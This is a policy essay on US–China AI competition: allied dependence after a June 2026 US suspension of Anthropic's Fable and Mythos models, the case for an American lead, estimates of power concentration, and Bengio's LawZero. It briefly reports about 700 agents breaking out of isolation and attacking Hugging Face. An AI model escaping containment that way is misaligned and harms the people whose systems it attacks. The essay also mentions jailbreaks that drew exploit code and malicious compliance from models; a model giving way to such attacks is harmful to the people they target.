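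Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay in control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check it. They would have to decide which operations count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine unless the limits were clear.

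An incident channel could still prevent a mistake from starting a war. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese network, officials could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as sabotage. The talks do much less about the commitment problem, because they don't limit how far ahead either country may get. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

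The agreements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Republicans had lost both houses of Congress two weeks earlier, and the economist Guo Shan told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he had promised. His term ends in January 2029, and nothing he told Xi in private will bind the next president.

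## How allies and other countries come to depend on the leading state

Most countries, including America's closest allies, rent American models, run them in American companies' data centres and buy American chips, so the United States can hurt them just by ending a service. China is less exposed because it builds its own frontier models and can retaliate if the United States threatens it.

### How a customer becomes dependent

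Dependence usually begins when a company or ministry rents a foreign model because it is the best available. The EU relies on outside providers for over 80% of its key digital products and services, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Francesca Musiani, a French researcher, told Raconteur that many European firms stay with American suppliers because those suppliers offer better performance and reach the market faster.

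Engineers then build other systems on top of the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, gives examples such as sales platforms, code-management tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a model. Some of these switch to the newest version automatically, so a company may not know everywhere it uses the model.

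By this stage, it is hard for a country to stop using the leading state's models quickly. Greenberg Traurig warns that before a company switches models, it may have to check its customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations, and test the replacement. A health service that used a foreign model to sort X-rays would have to repeat its safety tests on the replacement while patients waited.

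How fast a restriction takes effect depends on what the country rents or buys. A supplier can switch off a rented model within minutes, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. A cloud company can cut off its service just as quickly, and it also holds the customer's data. Chips the country has already installed keep working, but it can't add to them. A model whose weights the customer has downloaded also keeps working.

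### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how networks that benefit everyone can give one state power over the rest. Many global networks have a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. If the hubs fall under one state's laws, and that state has agencies able to use them, it can watch what passes through them, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, and deny others access, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

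Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

American AI companies are hubs of this kind. A foreign official who uses a model hosted by an American company to summarise a negotiating position sends that position to the company. Anthropic keeps customers' data from one of its newest models for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. This is a reasonable defence against hackers, but it also creates a record that the US government can demand. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American companies must hand over data in response to a valid legal demand even if they store it abroad.

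### Eighteen days in June 2026

The United States used the chokepoint on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

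At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's statement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that he tested Fable about once a minute with a script and lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

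The order came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company claimed to have *jailbroken* Mythos, or found a way round its safeguards. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. In his letter, Lutnick cited the more specific risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported this in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published in the Miami Herald.

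The other company was Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had got Fable, the public version, to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic reported that weaker models it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the order denied Europeans a capability they could already get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so outsiders could check the claim.

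On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed about 100 American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Allies had to wait, although the shutdown had weakened their cyber defences too, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

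Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company had also promised American officials expanded early access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The European Commission was still asking for access to Mythos on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), though it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

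### Executive discretion in a working democracy

The episode shows how much one official can do alone. Lutnick acted through a private letter to one company, as the government had done with Nvidia in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global 2026). The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it.

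It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, and model weights probably count as technology, but a customer who asks Claude a question never receives the weights. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The letter also covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied states, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. The department could reply that access amounts to release because foreign laboratories copy a model by collecting its answers.

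In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible. But he notes that export controls had not traditionally covered software that foreigners use online, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. He wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a published and fair procedure.

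American democracy continued to function in June. The press published the letter within four days, a legal technology company sued on 23 June, and members of both parties questioned Kessler in Congress. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, but none of these people or organizations had the power to restore access. The ban ended when Anthropic and the Commerce Department reached an understanding, and the department still claimed the power to impose such bans. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the department has tools to limit the spread of their models.

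Some evidence suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The two were already fighting in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so security worries were probably at least part of the reason for the order.

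This power already exists, which is the important point for Bengio's argument. A president who had escaped the control of Congress and the courts could send the same letter without a new law and tell foreign governments what he wanted in return. Lutnick's letter contained no such demand. It is evidence that the United States can deny its allies frontier AI within hours, but very weak evidence about whether American democracy is likely to break down.

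### National programmes and joint projects

European leaders responded by calling for frontier models of their own, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. In a plan on cybersecurity and AI published on 7 July, the European Commission acknowledged that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque decisions often determine who can use them (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

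Several countries had begun building alternatives before June. Most of the figures below come from Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and the Canadian figure comes from RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*.

| Programme | Scale | Stage or result | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres) | Up to €10 billion of public money, meant to attract at least €20 billion of private investment | Tender for up to seven sites opened on 30 July 2026 | A leading European model to run in them |
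| Japan's Noetra | 44 investing companies and organisations; a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips | Developing models for robots and industry | Chips outside American control |
| South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project | Public support for competing groups of companies | Four Korean models joined Epoch AI's list of notable models in the first half of 2026 | Models equal to the best American and Chinese ones |
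| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | £1.1 billion | Expanding domestic computing power | The scale of the American companies |

The European total of €30 billion (about $35 billion) is to be spent over several years, while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, much of it on AI. Anton Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, calls the debate about home-grown frontier AI "unserious" because supporters of the idea have neither the money nor a plan for dealing with American coercion.

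Countries have also tried working together. In April the Canadian AI company Cohere formed an alliance with Germany's Aleph Alpha (Fortune, 2026). News came on 24 November that Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden were joining France to set up an international AI defence centre. Its aims are to share good practice, anticipate advances and develop practical solutions, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The centre could help armed forces choose and test AI, but they would still need frontier models built by others.

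Chinese models offer another way to rely less on the United States. Companies can download near-frontier Chinese models and run them cheaply, which makes it harder to justify spending billions on a European or Japanese equivalent. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. One of them, Kazakhstan, also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs.

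The US government may not tolerate this for long. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Brookings points out that the wording could cover a joint project by allies as easily as a Chinese organisation. It isn't known whether the department sent the letter.

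### How much independence these efforts give

*The Two Empires of AI*, by the British politician Tom Tugendhat and Christopher Ahlberg, defines AI sovereignty as the ability to build, run and secure highly capable systems without anyone else's permission. They think only the United States and China have enough skilled people, energy and money under their own control. None of the programmes in the table would change that. Even Noetra, which is building its own models, needs Nvidia chips, whose export the United States can restrict.

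Thorsten Holz, a security researcher quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, sets a lower standard: being able to keep using critical technology during a conflict. A country could meet this standard for a while if it had its own data centres and had already tested a downloaded model in its hospitals and ministries. The best open models are roughly four to eight months behind the frontier, which would be acceptable for many public services.

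Cyber defence is harder, because attackers may have the newest systems. Downloaded models also become outdated, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that companies may stop releasing model weights. A Chinese model could contain a hidden loyalty that buyers can't find. So a country with this kind of reserve could probably get through another 18-day suspension, but it would fall steadily behind if one lasted for years.

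The scientists disagreed about what Europe should do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants it to develop and operate its own models, because the United States can switch off American ones at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models such as Fable. He would secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible threats in trade policy. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, since the company had to obey the US government. Any promise of access would have to come from that government, and the next administration could break it.

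Brookings recommends a position between these two, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the most expensive work, such as large training runs, and concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and other services where buyers care who controls the system. It estimates that this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible public funds could supply only tens of billions.

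### No vote in the leading country

Only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, can vote out an administration that restricts AI. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested or governed. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but British users still lost access under the June order.

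Political philosophers call one version of this complaint the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, it would give foreigners a vote on American interest rates, so most people who accept it limit it in some way. One narrower version gives a say only to people whom a state coerces. Under that version, the US government could answer that its order bound Anthropic, and that foreign customers only lost a service they had no right to. It could add that no country lets foreigners vote on whether it sells them missiles.

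That answer is fairly strong for Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert. It is weaker for Fable, a general product for the public. The United States had also encouraged other countries to rely on its technology. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The allies got no warning in June, and a government that urges its allies to build on its products owes them at least some before it withdraws those products.

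### What allies could withhold

Allies have leverage even though their citizens can't vote in American elections. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chip-printing machines, optics, silicon wafers and high-bandwidth memory that the American AI industry can't easily replace. The Gulf states have capital and energy for data centres. American companies want to sell in Europe, and EU regulation has already changed how some of them behave.

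Talent is another source of leverage, because American laboratories depend on foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that the June order could have barred some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. But talented people often move to where the companies are. Tugendhat and Ahlberg give the example of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Its researchers still work in London, but American export controls would apply to the laboratory in a crisis.

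This kind of leverage works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-printing machines, factories could keep using the ones they had, whereas Fable's users lost access in an evening. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would be the first big victim. South Korea could do damage sooner by withholding memory chips, but it relies on American troops for its defence. Brookings advises allies not to threaten to withhold these supplies, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

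Allies would also have to act together. France initially opposed Pax Silica, but the EU signed up to it in late June, while the ban on Fable was still in force, instead of withholding its signature until Europeans regained access. This is only one case, and European officials may have expected the ban to end soon anyway.

Chip-making equipment and rich markets are also concentrated in a few countries. Kenya and Bangladesh have little that American AI companies need, so the leverage of Europe and East Asia doesn't answer the legitimacy objection for Kenyans and Bangladeshis. Even the countries that have leverage now could lose it if AI helped the United States learn to make the chip-making machines and memory it imports. They would then have less to withhold just as they came to depend more on American AI.

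## The case for one democracy keeping the lead

Supporters of an American lead in frontier AI start by comparing it with a Chinese lead. China is already an autocracy, so if it took the lead, a ruler who answers to no voters or independent courts would immediately have the most capable systems. In the United States, that would happen only after democratic checks broke down. Many supporters accept that a president could abuse the technology, but they think the likely alternative is worse.

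### From *Situational Awareness* to the 2028 scenarios

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential early case for this in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and he thought a dictator with superintelligence could end all opposition at home and overpower other countries. He argued that only a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to make its systems safe. He trusted that the American government would be kept in check by its courts, its laws and generals who would refuse an illegal order.

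Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the 38-page essay warned of damage to civilisation itself unless people acted quickly and well. In May his company set out the case for a lead in more detail. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two ways the competition with China could look in two years' time:

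| | Commanding American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| American policy since 2026 | Tighter chip controls and action against copying | Loopholes left open, or controls loosened |
| Use in other countries | American AI nearly everywhere except a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
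| Security | The American advantage deters aggression | Chinese hackers get into important systems in most countries |

To reach the first outcome, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese companies out of foreign data centres that use American chips, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. The Commerce Department's November restrictions already do part of this. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry has. Anthropic would gain commercially, since these measures would weaken competitors that sell similar models for less.

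Three separate claims support the case for a lead: an autocracy would otherwise be ahead, a lead leaves time for safety work, and democracies can correct their mistakes. Anthropic focuses on the first. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and AI could do that work for them. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. The Chinese military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Communist Party would have been the first to use its hacking ability.

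Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He sees some truth in the claim about Mythos, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a company to share the flaws its model found. But the rules are unclear about whom they cover, and he doubts the ministry in charge could handle all the reports.

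### The limits Amodei would put on democracies

Amodei says democracies trying to stay ahead should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He names four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI that advises on strategy.

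He would forbid democracies outright to use mass surveillance or propaganda at home. The Decoder reports that he finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder cases, and that his main concern is that too few people would have "fingers on the button". A complete ban on autonomous weapons would remove that danger, but it would leave a democracy without weapons its enemies might have.

Amodei also wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A government that builds tools to influence or watch the Chinese public has most of what it needs to do the same to Americans. Americans would then depend on the law and the people who run the tools to protect them. The policy would give Chinese leaders another reason to fear an American lead.

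A developer can't enforce these limits alone, as Anthropic found when it tried to keep two of them in its Pentagon contract. Amodei has since proposed more oversight of developers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to ANI. A second part describes five things AI legislation needs to include, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.

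### Whether a lead buys caution

A company that is a year ahead can delay a release for three months of tests and still be ahead, but a company that is only two months ahead would lose its lead. Anthropic expects close competition with China to push companies to skip safety measures and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

There is evidence that Chinese developers currently take less care than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI, the American government's testing centre, applied a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. These results are a good reason to prefer American developers to Chinese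 ones, but they don't show that American developers would become more careful if their country's lead grew.

American companies are also racing one another. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a small number of American laboratories share the frontier. If OpenAI held back a model for three months, Google or Anthropic might overtake it, no matter how far behind China was. American companies were already ahead of China in July, when OpenAI relaxed some of its safety protocols for a hacking test. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and at least 700 broke out and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Burg and Jekielek, 2026, *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*).

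The government could use the country's lead to proceed more cautiously by making all the large companies slow down together. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, recommends this and told Burg and Jekielek that it would slow China too, because much of China's progress comes from following American work. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for six. If China kept going at full speed, the lead would shrink to two months. If the pause halved China's pace, the lead would be five months. Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories rely on copying supports Kokotajlo's argument, although those laboratories could keep learning from models already on sale for some time after a pause began.

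Theft is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to use a lead this way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed using it for safety reasons, the system or the techniques behind it would probably leak or be stolen. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano would pause progress on frontier algorithms until both security and safety research were ready. On his view, a company that can't protect its weights would gain much less than a year of extra time from a one-year lead.

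Ding isn't convinced that a large lead is safer. He cites a theoretical model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which teams race to build AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. When each team knows only its own strength, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability and less dangerous at higher ones. The model is too simple to settle policy, but it shows that having fewer competitors doesn't necessarily lead to more care.

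Ding also warns that tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety, particularly if verifying an agreement requires monitoring equipment on the chips. Anthropic instead expects China to cooperate most when the United States is far ahead. China might well have more reason to bargain then, but it would also find American promises harder to believe. A lead probably makes caution easier, but using it that way depends on rules that bind every American developer and on security good enough to prevent theft.

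### Whether a democracy could still correct itself

Bengio trusts democracies with dangerous technology because critics and voters can correct mistakes, and in the United States they still can. In 2026 a federal court blocked much of the government's retaliation against Anthropic, and voters took both houses of Congress from the president's party, neither of which could have happened in China.

Courts and elections can correct a democracy's ordinary mistakes, such as releasing a model too early, but they are a much weaker reason to trust it with a technology that might end the democracy, because a president who seizes power attacks those same courts and elections. Anthropic's argument about dictators applies to him as well. If AI frees China's rulers from their dependence on human enforcers, it could do the same for an American president, and Aschenbrenner's generals could no longer stop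 him by refusing orders.

Dean Ball makes a broader version of this point in *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay for OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team that he says reflects only his own views. Ball adds taxpayers to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs. If a state could also draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages, the public would have little left to bargain with. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted in 1788 that written limits alone would restrain people who wanted more power.

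Democratic correction is also slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Americans elect a new Congress every two years. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time.

Anthropic lists four fronts of the competition with China: the intelligence of the models, their use at home, their spread abroad, and political stability, which it calls resilience. It says resilience will be important and then leaves it aside. That is a large omission in a case for American leadership, since Bengio's objection is that the leading democracy may not stay stable.

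### Choices other than America or China

In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones in 2028. They were four to eight months behind in 2026, so the gap between the models would be roughly what it is now, although Anthropic also mentions China overtaking the United States in its introduction. The scenario is frightening because it assumes that China would put its slightly weaker AI to work faster. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability within weeks.

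Ding, who has studied how more than ten general-purpose technologies spread, disagrees. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. China is often slow to adopt what its companies invent. For example, Chinese firms use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has giants such as Alibaba Cloud. Ding expects AI to require similar reorganisation, and points to an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers had AI write an entire software product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up its work.

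One reader objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility of very rapid improvement in AI, and hacking remains an exception to slow adoption. But if Ding is right that AI will spread slowly in most other uses, it is less dangerous for China to keep pace than Anthropic fears, and the United States also gains less from a two-year lead.

He also thinks that choosing between American and Chinese AI is partly a false choice. The American company Perplexity lets its customers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Using a good Chinese model therefore doesn't always mean accepting Chinese political controls.

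There are several ways to avoid relying on one leader. Bengio wants a group of democracies to work together. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would regulate AI jointly so that neither had to race. The plan's scenario, which runs to 2040, assumes America makes only good choices, so it is better as a goal than as a forecast. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam prefers many competing developers and openly available models that people can use to check one another. He says he would change his mind if he believed a single model could cause human extinction.

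Each of these alternatives has its own dangers. Joint regulation depends on the two governments trusting each other's promises, which they have trouble doing, and open models help attackers as well as defenders. But a supporter of an American lead still has to show that it is better than these alternatives, and not only better than a Chinese lead, which is the easiest comparison to win.

### The November 2026 estimates

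*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, estimates the likelihood of different ways a few people could take control. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI does what the people controlling it intend.

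Presidents, prime ministers and dictators play a part in most of the 23%, according to nonplus. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies and an elected leader joining forces with a major AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The 23% applies only if both of those assumptions hold. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of then being solved, would put this part of the risk at about 7%. If alignment failed, the main danger would be the AI itself.

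These estimates come from gut judgment and a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. Splitting a question into steps can expose a mistake in reasoning, but it doesn't add evidence, and small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot. If a route had four steps, each 70% likely, its probability would be 24%. At 60% for each step it would be 13%, and at 80% it would be 41%.

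Other people's guesses are very different. Another forum post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives stable autocracy a chance of more than 50% as the default result of current trends, while Bryan Caplan put the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government at 5%. The three figures are for different outcomes under different assumptions, so they should not be averaged. The 23% is one person's judgement and is less useful than the ranking, which puts the danger that Anthropic stresses beside one very close to Bengio's.

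### Comparing the two risks

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *a* be the chance that an autocracy gains a dominant lead if the United States doesn't try to keep its own, and *b* the smaller chance that this happens even if it does try. Let *f* be the chance that the United States keeps a dominant lead and its democracy then fails, leaving a ruler with that power. If both outcomes are equally bad, and an American breakdown does not endanger the world when nobody is far ahead, then keeping the lead is safer when

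*b* + (1 − *b*)*f* < *a*, or *f* < (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

With *b* at 5%, the highest acceptable risk of domestic failure is:

| Chance of an autocratic lead without an American effort (*a*) | Keeping the lead is safer if *f* is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 16% |
| 40% | 37% |

If an established democracy has a 0.5% yearly risk of breakdown, *f* over ten years is about 5%. The lead is clearly worth keeping if *a* is 20%, and the choice is roughly even if *a* is 10%. If a country faces a 5% yearly risk during a four-year crisis and 0.5% afterwards, *f* is 21%, and the lead is worth keeping only if *a* is above about 25%. V-Dem's low rating of the United States for 2025 therefore matters a lot to this argument, even for someone who fears China.

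The two outcomes may not be equally bad. Americans have a long tradition of opposition parties and local self-government, so an American autocracy might be easier to remove. If that made an American autocracy half as harmful, the 16% threshold would double to 32%. But competing for the lead could start a war or cause an accident. If the competition added 10 percentage points of equally serious risk, the threshold would fall from 16% to 5%.

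*a* depends on what the United States would do instead. Giving China unlimited access to advanced chips would raise it. A slowdown that left the chip controls in place would raise it much less, because China would still have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and could not overtake American models just by copying them. Neither of Anthropic's two scenarios combines a slowdown with chip controls.

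How the United States keeps its lead also affects *f*. Limits on selling chips to China give a president little new power over American developers, although the June order against Anthropic shows that he can use export law against them too. A single government project might add months to the lead, but it would put the president and the leading developers in one organisation, which comes close to the alliance that nonplus fears. Forethought also warns that government centralisation could leave a few people in control of AI. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead can therefore support the chip controls and still oppose a single government project.

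## Sharing advanced AI among several democracies

If several democracies had advanced AI, as Bengio proposes, the others could restrain one that stopped being democratic. Other proposals include sharing the technology through an American-led partnership or an international company with weighted votes, publishing model weights for everyone, and stopping all countries from building superintelligence. The proposals differ most in what would happen if the United States, which has most of the chips, stopped being democratic.

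### Bengio's network of laboratories

In his 2023 essay, Bengio asked governments to regulate AI and pay for safety research. In case these measures were not enough, he also wanted a network of independent non-profit laboratories in democratic countries to develop defences against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories.

He doubts that companies could do this work. For example, an AI that can't act on its own is safer, but it has fewer uses and would earn a company less. A company would also want to hide its discoveries from competitors, and might then pull far ahead of everyone else. Governments might also be tempted to use new AI against foreign rivals or political opponents at home. He therefore wants the member countries to negotiate the funding together, under rules that forbid the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance.

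The laboratories would share their progress with one another and compete a little, as academic groups do. They would keep secret from everyone else any discovery that made AI more capable, as well as their defensive methods, because a rogue AI could read published defences and plan around them. Safe applications in fields such as medicine would go to universities and companies. An umbrella organisation would set common standards and might pool some of the funding and computing power. It would also work with a global body that included non-democracies. Bengio suggests a link to the United Nations, so that a few rich countries don't gain power at the expense of poorer ones.

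The secrecy is hard to reconcile with his reasons for trusting democracies. He thinks they make safer decisions because many people can question them, yet few outsiders could question a secret laboratory that worked closely with national security agencies. Independence also protects a laboratory better against an ordinary government than against a coup. A usurper could send soldiers to the building and gain access to everything the network had shared by then.

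### His position in 2026, and LawZero

Bengio now puts more weight on binding rules for everyone. In December 2025 he argued that countries should manage advanced AI as a global public good. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from 23 September 2026, says that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then safe to release. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, as companies do in other dangerous industries, and would have to report security incidents.

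He named concentrated power as one of three global threats in that speech but did not mention the network. A week earlier, he had compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for treaties, institutions and "democratic safeguards", according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. In a 2025 presentation, Bengio said such treaties would need hardware and software that let countries verify compliance.

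In 2023 he feared that licences would leave too much power with the few laboratories that held them. Independent experts and international agreements would reduce that danger as long as governments respected them. But a president no longer constrained by Congress and the courts could make the licensing office approve his own project and reject all others.

Yoshua Bengio's non-profit laboratory, LawZero, is the closest thing so far to the network. He launched it in June 2025 out of Mila, his institute in Montreal. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to reason from evidence and have no goals of its own. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the system as a kind of babysitter for other AI systems, since it would monitor and restrain AI agents.

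LawZero at first depended on donors, including the Gates Foundation, and had raised just over US$35 million when The Logic published *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff and that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support it. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million, slightly more than half the total. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

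LawZero has three features that Bengio described in 2023: it is a non-profit, it focuses on safety, and it receives public money from more than one democracy. But it is one organisation with its main computers in one country, so it doesn't provide the several independent laboratories that the network was meant to provide. If Canada's democracy failed, the Berlin office would not have an equally powerful system to counter the one in Canada. No one has created the umbrella organisation either.

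The governments' motives are mixed too. BetaKit quotes LawZero as saying its non-profit form insulates it from market and government pressure. Yet the Canadian and German ministers who announced the money praised it for strengthening their countries' technological sovereignty, and Canada's industry minister spoke of helping Canadian industries compete. These national goals are ordinary and fall well short of seeking dominance, but Bengio wanted to keep such goals out of the laboratories.

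The largest difference is scale. C$300 million is a little over US$200 million, about what the five big American technology companies will spend on capital investment every three hours in 2026. That may be enough to build a good monitor for other people's models, but it can't give Canada and Germany anything like the "comparable AI power" that Bengio wanted the surviving democracies to have.

### How much safety extra members add

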